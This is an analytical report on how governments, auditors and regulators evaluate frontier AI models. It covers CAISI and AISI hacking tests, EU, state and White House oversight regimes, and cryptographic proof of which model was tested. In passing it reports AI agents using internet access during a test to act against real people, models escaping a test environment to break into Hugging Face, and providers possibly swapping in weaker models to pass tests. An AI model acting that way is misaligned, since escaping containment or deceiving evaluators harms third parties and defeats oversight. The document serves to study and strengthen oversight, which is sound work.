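| Jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, American models 8% |
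| False or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American industry, and President Trump had directed CAISI, in his AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The government therefore had an interest in the result, and its laboratory, CAISI, chose both the tests and the comparison models.

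This doesn't make the scores wrong, but it could affect which tests the laboratory ran. A test made up of Chinese state narratives cannot show whether American models repeat falsehoods that favor the US government. The cost finding relies on a single American model, and choosing another might have reversed it. The jailbreaking result matters to a business that uses R1-0528 unmodified, but much less to a determined criminal, who could download the weights and remove the safeguards.

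CAISI answered some of these worries in its later work. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. It also explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini for the cost comparison because it was the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, a result CAISI would probably not have published if it were trying to make DeepSeek look bad.

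### How far behind is V4?

CAISI's main conclusion was that V4 lagged the frontier by about eight months. CAISI inferred this using a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch AI's index. The simpler version has no slopes and applies to single tasks rather than whole benchmarks. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

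V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Held out from the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | Yes |
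| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | No |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | No |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–97% | 92–95% | No |

V4 trails by 14 to 17 points on the first three and is close or ahead on the others. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each. If we apply that rule to these nine benchmarks, the three with large gaps carry half the weight. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics could use the same scores to argue that V4 had caught up.

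The two held-out tests are worth taking seriously because they are the ones DeepSeek could least easily have trained for. But V4's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only a subset of the puzzles and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. Britain's AISI got a different answer on hacking, estimating that V4 and another open model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both laboratories could be right, since they used different tests, but AISI's shorter lag is a little odd because hacking is one of V4's weakest areas.

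### What open weights allow

An outsider can download V4, apply the settings CAISI listed, and run the public benchmarks with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. DeepSeek cannot refuse access or quietly replace the downloaded model. The outsider also gets white-box access, which helps most with ruling out a capability. CAISI ran the model on cloud machines it chose, which kept its private questions off DeepSeek's servers.

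CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to make sure it had set up the model properly. It warned that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits.

But outsiders cannot reproduce the eight-month estimate. They don't have the PortBench questions, and when CAISI published the evaluation, it had promised but not yet released a full description of that test and of CAISI's statistical method. Open weights let outsiders check the model's own scores, but to measure the gap they also need comparable scores for the American models, whose weights are closed.

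That difficulty was greater in the next Chinese case, UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The laboratories ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3.

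On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the leading American models, which the laboratories did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of such flaws, the rule of three would put K3's true rate of running its own code below about 7%, at least with the prompts and tools it had.

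Anyone can check K3's 32% figure once Moonshot publishes the weights. To check the 76.2% figure, outsiders would need to know which American models the laboratories tested. Even then, they would get versions with the safeguards on, while the laboratories tested the models with the safeguards switched off.

K3 also attacked The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network that models try to break into). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models averaged 28.5. But it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, so it can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once it has a way in.

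### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which AISI built. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026 as "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. AISI could test the claim, as few others could, because Anthropic had given it access before deployment.

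AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The second was a multi-step attack called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

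Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI also wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

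A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, a version saved further on in training, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The change on The Last Ones could be luck. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would succeed three or fewer times in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six or more times in about another quarter. Finishing Cooling Tower, a range that no model had finished before, is better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger.

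Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that sceptics who found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 were often misled by scores from an early checkpoint, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger one. AISI's first report was accurate but probably understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

AISI's tests support part of Anthropic's claim, showing a clear advance in the model's ability to carry out attacks. Epoch AI also found an advance, combining about fifteen benchmarks to estimate that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). AISI's tests provide less evidence about the model's ability to find flaws in real software. Recorded flaws at 21 organisations rose sharply after the launch, but so did spending on finding them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software,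 the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI's work also shows the limits of what AISI published. Its analysts had to read many of AISI's scores off charts. They could not use the Cooling Tower result because AISI gave the number of complete attacks but not the average number of steps.

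AISI's measurements had a ceiling too. AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, and limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Even under that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

### A harder test

AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer networks, reviewed the design. AISI had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model broke in on all 12 runs, at a median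 cost of $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The calculation for repeated failures also works for repeated successes. Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so we can be fairly confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time on this range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not show what ordinary customers could do with the model.

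OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its policy, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A model reaches this level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. Zero Energy is good evidence that the model meets the second criterion, but it is only one simulated network, so it cannot establish the first.

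### Official secrets

Governments can use evidence that should not be published. Testers can better judge whether a model would help someone attack a power station if they know which groups are trying and what is stopping them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, notes that detailed work of this kind often needs highly sensitive information about how harm could occur and who might cause it. A state can vet its staff, store the material securely and prosecute leaks. Developers may also be more willing to share trade secrets with a laboratory that sells no competing model.

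The public and outside reviewers without security clearance then receive only an attestation. Secrecy also makes mistakes and convenient omissions harder to notice. The Kimi K3 assessment left the American models unnamed, possibly for security reasons or commercial confidentiality, and readers cannot tell which.

Some of this secrecy is easier to defend than the rest. Publishing the layout of a cyber range would let developers train models on it, and publishing a successful attack could help criminals. Neither reason justifies withholding the average number of steps that a model completed. A laboratory can also let other officials review its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre's review of Zero Energy gives some assurance that the network was realistic, though the centre and the laboratory are both part of the British government.

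AISI has given the public one reason to trust it by reporting its own failure. In August 2026, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of the work by October. The incident also shows that testers need oversight, particularly when they run models with the safeguards off.

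### Testing by invitation

AISI argues that independent evaluators can check companies' claims without a conflict of interest, find weaknesses that developers missed, and warn governments of new risks. It did not claim to certify models as safe, because it considered the science too young. The Mythos Preview case supports the argument about warning, because ministers and companies learned from someone other than the seller that the model could take over a network.

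But AISI, like METR, needs developers' permission to test their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes its work as a partnership with industry and says it is not trying to impose requirements.

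The companies' willingness to share models with AISI turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

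The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that Washington had dropped the request. The interruption lasted 17 days, more than four times as long as AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a developer could have launched a model in that time without a British test.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should also do work that needs no privileged access, such as setting requirements for private testing firms. That would make the institute more secure, but it would not replace early tests of closed models, which few others can do. Open models can be tested without privileged access. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model from the autumn matched a closed one from June on three new ranges. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to examine the abilities of today's closed models in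 comparable open models within months, but too late to influence decisions to release the closed ones.

The arrangement also treats developers unevenly. DeepSeek cannot stop CAISI from testing a model whose weights it has published, while a company that keeps its weights private can refuse. Governments can therefore count on testing the models that outsiders can already check.

### The five checks

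"GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy" is a specific claim that another run could contradict. "Eight months behind" can be tested only with a list of benchmarks and their weights, and "American AI dominates" can't be tested.

The public can obtain V4's weights and most of the questions CAISI used on it, but not PortBench, AISI's ranges or versions of closed models that lack safeguards. A third party could repeat AISI's tests only if both AISI and the developer agreed. Another government would need the same permissions unless its own law gave it greater powers, which the next section covers.

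CAISI published the formula behind its estimate of V4's lag, so anyone can criticise the assumptions. An outsider would need the task-by-task results for all 35 models to repeat the fit. AISI uses argument to extend its findings from a simulated network to a real one, and it states most of the reasons to doubt that step itself.

Readers have to rely on the laboratory to say which version of a model it tested only when the weights are closed. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show how much the version can matter. For both open and closed models, readers cannot tell which other tests the laboratory ran.

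A government laboratory answers to ministers, who may want to promote an industry or placate an ally. AISI largely agreed with Anthropic about Mythos Preview and with OpenAI about Astra, so neither case shows how freely AISI could report that a developer had understated a danger.

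## What regulators may demand and what the public may see

Britain's AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview only because Anthropic allowed it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has not needed such permission. It can demand documents from the developer of any general-purpose model sold in the EU, test the model itself, and fine companies that refuse. The White House relies on a promise, and American states rely mainly on what developers publish.

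To compare these regimes, suppose a large developer releases Model Q and announces that it cannot give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon. Under the company's policy, a model reaches that threshold if it passes a test of laboratory planning in more than 10% of attempts. The published report lists 50 attempts and no passes, which puts the 95% upper limit on the pass rate at about 6%. Staff also made 50 attempts with a search tool attached, and Model Q passed nine of them, or 18%, but they left these out of the report because they thought the set-up was unrealistic. The company's claim is probably wrong, and the evidence against it is in the company's files.

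| Regime | Who can demand evidence | Who can test the model | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints | Little by right | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | The attorney general, in an investigation | Nobody by right | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York |
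| Illinois, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the company hires, and the attorney general in an investigation | The auditor, if the audit calls for it | The same summaries and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses, as far as the company agrees | The same auditor | Nothing by right | None |

### Europe's power to ask

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from a provider. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls Article 91 the foundation of the whole system, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about a model. Providers can be fined for failing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

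If the AI Office asked for every test of Model Q's biological abilities and the company left out the 50 attempts with the search tool, the company could be fined, whatever its staff believed about the rule-out. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. However, the AI Office's request would have to be broad enough, because a request for the evidence behind the published report might produce only the 50 failures.

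The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

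### Europe's power to test

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model, but only to judge compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the office's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult the board of national representatives. It may also begin with a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

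The detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force on 10 August. They allow the European Commission to request access to a model through an ordinary interface, and to its source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Testers can have every level of access that the company's employees have, and may inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They can therefore get both white-box and outside-the-box access. METR's November assessment relied on records and AISI's work relies on tests, but the Commission could use both.

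It can also order the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep private test questions secret.

With these powers, an expert could attach a search tool to Model Q and repeat the test. If the model passes 18% of the time with the tool, the expert would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one pass in 16 attempts. An expert who repeated only the published set-up would probably see none, and the Commission would then have backed a mistaken rule-out.

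The regulation also covers experts' independence in more detail than most American rules do. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible because few people can test these models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build the models.

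### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission is known to have used only one of these formal powers, the request for information. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. It is unclear whether the companies offered this access or the Commission demanded it. On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall a model.

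Several Europeans doubt that the AI Office can keep up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. According to the same report, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear what the AI Office could do when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

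That exemption would also make it harder to use these powers to examine the question METR studied at Anthropic, because much of the evidence there concerned models the company had not released.

The AI Office now has other ways to learn what it should ask about. Anyone can submit a complaint, companies that build on a model have their own channel, and people who work with a provider can confidentially report it. For Model Q, the confidential channel is the most promising, because an employee who knew about the nine passes could tell the office which records to request, while a member of the public would have no reason to suspect the passes existed.

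### What the Code of Practice promises

The Act does not require a provider to bring in outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, but the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that explains how providers can meet their obligations. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

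Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a systemic-risk model, as well as testing it themselves. The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the external tests if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

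The first exception saves repeated work on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, using benchmark scores and what it knows about the two models. If its tests of Model Q were too weak to reveal the ability, they could also make the model look as safe as its predecessor. The second exception could become routine if good evaluators remain scarce, although a company that used it often would have to explain itself to the AI Office.

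The Code's terms for research after release are unusually generous. Signatories must give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. That last version matters here, because the public version of Model Q would probably refuse to answer questions about biological weapons. But "suitable" leaves much to the company, which also sets the criteria for choosing applicants. (The next section but one considers how much access is adequate.)

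### What Europe keeps confidential

The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets and source code. Complaining about a model does not give anyone a right to see the evidence, and the implementing regulation does not oblige the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds. Signatories of the Code publish a summary of their risk assessment if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, but send the full report to the AI Office.

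The regulation improves on METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which let the company alone decide what to redact. In a case that may end in a fine, the European Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and briefly describe what it has redacted. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first warn the company and consider its objections.

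These rules exist mainly to let an accused company see the case against it, not to inform the public. Still, they show that someone other than the developer can decide which redactions are justified without making the whole file public.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on their own websites, whereas the EU requires disclosure to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California report is public, but nobody outside the company has a right to see the evidence behind it.

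A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. It must also state how far third-party evaluators took part; a developer that used none can say so. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card, the report that companies usually publish with a model, can meet these requirements. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the nature of each redaction.

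New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state legislature first passed a stricter version that required audits, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that this requirement was dropped in negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". The amended law follows California's template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

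Under either law, the public would read that Model Q failed all 50 attempts. A biosecurity expert could publicly object that the company should have tried a search tool, and the company could answer that no realistic user would work that way. The expert would have no right to see the nine passes or to test the model without safeguards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce these laws, so the expert could not sue the company.

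The attorney general could argue that the report was materially misleading. But SB 53 excuses a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Model Q's evaluators sincerely thought the search tool was unrealistic, so the case would depend on whether that opinion was reasonable. The case would probably never start without an informant. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues that without third-party verification the law risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases. The error in Model Q's report is serious, but enforcement could miss it because nobody lied.

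The penalty is also small for a leading developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity might cost it far more, but only if someone discovers the problem.

The state laws cover risks from developers' internal use of their models more clearly than Europe's powers do. Large developers in California must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The public does not see these summaries, but officials may learn from them about a risk from a model that the company never sells.

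### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first of these state laws to require an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that those processes work.

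Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

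An auditor of Model Q could therefore compare the published report with the company's test records and find the nine passes. This would be easiest if the auditor asked for a list of every run instead of starting from the results in the report. Under the law, the auditor must describe any material departure from its requirements, and omitting a result above the company's own threshold should count as one. The company could argue that the runs with the search tool were an experiment and not part of the assessment.

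Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove the 18% figure on public safety grounds, but would have to explain the redaction where possible. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, unlike readers of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Under the Act, the state also receives a redacted copy, so the attorney general may start with less information than the auditor. Because the audit is annual, Model Q could be on the market for many months before anyone examined its records.

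The law has two other weaknesses. Michael Power's criticism of audits applies to the first, which is that the audit covers only compliance with the Act and the company's own framework, so an auditor need not run any tests or judge whether 10% was a sensible threshold. The second is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

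### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short agreement on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive all the reports and see that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties. It suggests that these measures may eventually become law.

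The external auditor has the narrow task of assessing whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If Model Q's developer intended to test the model without a search tool, its controls operated as intended. A thorough auditor might still ask why the nine passes did not count, and the board committee could order a correction. But the board could instead release the model, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the public.

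Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped design. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could bring her firm business and exclude some of its competitors. Her objection is still easy to confirm, because the quoted wording requires the auditor to be independent without defining independence. Her commercial interest matters more when she recommends accreditation. METR and AISI are not accounting firms, and a rule based on accounting qualifications could exclude some of the people best able to test a model.

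There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary agreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend. A law could lock in a poor method for years. The accord also covers six companies more than a year before Illinois's first audits, which gives them a chance to find out what works. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the signing that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

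Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

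Uncertainty about testing methods is a good reason not to write the tests into law, but a much weaker reason to leave independence undefined. Illinois banned financial interests and fees that depend on the result, though it prescribed no test, and the Commission's rules on experts do not require a mature science. The signatories could adopt similar rules without waiting for Congress. They could also promise to publish the auditors' main findings, which would give the public some way to tell whether the accord was working.

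### Proposals that would go further

The most ambitious federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have outsiders examine the models themselves. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI would license and supervise "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the audits would happen twice a year, but describes the verifiers as state-licensed.

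*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, compares it to a crash test. Verifiers would have to use their own tools and methods to check that a system does not pose a catastrophic threat, not just confirm that the company had followed its policy. A verifier of Model Q could attach a search tool even if the company's policy left it out. If the model then passed too often, an attorney general could ask a court to stop its deployment. Fathom notes that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government a more advisory role.

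IAPP also reports that the draft would protect verifiers from some lawsuits. This could help them publish bad news about a rich client, but it would remove one consequence of careless work. Loi and Spielkamp argue that auditors must themselves be accountable, which suggests that CAISI would need to inspect the verifiers' work and withdraw licences when necessary.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to ML Strategies, a consultancy. That could replace Illinois's audits with stronger federal ones, but if Congress kept the override and weakened the audits, outsiders would lose one of the few rights they are due to gain. A later text from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as the Illinois law, so federal and state drafters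 are at least working from similar definitions.

In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the civil penalties in their bill at up to $250,000 per violation per day. Penalties for one violation left uncorrected for a year could reach $91 million, which would give the developer of Model Q much more reason to correct its report quickly than a single $1 million penalty would.

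States have been working on the definitions the accord lacks. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that two California legislators were coordinating their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to set safety standards for independent assessments. Virginia ordered a study of independent verifiers, including whether a licensing scheme was feasible, with a report due by November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*).

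### The five checks

Model Q's rule-out is testable because the company's policy names a test and a limit of 10%. The state laws require large developers to describe their thresholds, but not this precisely. The laws also punish misleading statements, which may encourage companies to be vaguer. The Commission needs precise claims less because it can investigate the risk directly.

The public can see only summaries under any of these regimes. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the underlying records, while an auditor under the accord has only the access the company grants. The Commission formally has the broadest access, but its staff is small, so it has to choose which models to examine.

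A checker needs the test, the conditions and the individual results to repeat the inference. The Commission can demand all three. Illinois requires companies to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format to make verification easier, but the format does not help a checker recover results that a summary leaves out.

The Commission can check which model the company tested by examining the weights and the computers that host it. Its strongest tool for getting complete results is the fine for incomplete answers, which gives a company a reason to disclose results that the Commission does not know about. Illinois's auditors could compare the report with the company's records, though the company might withhold some. In California and New York, regulators would probably learn of omitted results only if an employee came forward.

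Experts who work for the Commission can report everything to it but must keep business secrets from the public. Auditors in Illinois can expect their findings to be published, except for redactions the company can justify. Under the accord, an auditor reports to a committee of the company's board and has no assurance that anyone else will learn of Model Q's nine passes.

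## Cryptographic proof of which model was tested

European inspectors may examine Model Q's weights on the computers that host it. Most other testers send questions over the internet and have to take the company's word for which model answered. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which weights produced an answer without revealing them.

### Substituted models

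Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that a user could get text from the wrong source because a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the reply on its way to the user. *NANOZK*, which presents another proof system, adds that a provider could store the model's weights less precisely to save money, or resend an old answer. Сизов (2026) points out in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that a company could also swap in a more expensive model to inflate its test results. A company that wanted the test to find no dangerous ability would instead give the tester a weaker model.

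The swap could also come after the test. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that an auditor needs to know whether the running model is the one third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

Testers can't reliably detect a swap by reading the answers, because a substitute may write well too. Asking the same question twice doesn't help much either, because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes, commercial models can give different answers even when set to always choose the most probable token. Testers could compare average scores over hundreds of questions, but would probably miss a small difference. Users noticed that the ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was unusual because they could download the released version and compare the two, which nobody can do with a closed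 model.

### How a provider proves an answer

Engineers call running a trained model "inference", so Anthropic calls the technique provable inference. The term has nothing to do with inferring a capability from a score. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof. It is a short file that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The most detailed press account of the technical report, by 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, describes a procedure with four steps:

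1. The provider encodes the weights, calculates a commitment from them and publishes it. The commitment works like a fingerprint, so a proof made with other weights will not match it.
2. The provider answers a request in the usual way and keeps a full record.
3. Separate hardware repeats the calculation, logs every multiplication, rounding and other operation, and produces a proof that these operations used the committed weights and led to the stated output.
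4. The user runs a checking program on the commitment, the input, the output and the proof.

The proof connects a model's answers to a specific weights file. A company could publish an ordinary fingerprint of the file without a proof, but outsiders don't have the file to check it against, and the fingerprint alone would not show that the file produced any particular answer.

It may seem strange that someone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple example shows the principle, although FlashProve's own protocol is far more elaborate. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Suppose a provider claims that *AB* = *C*, where

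$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

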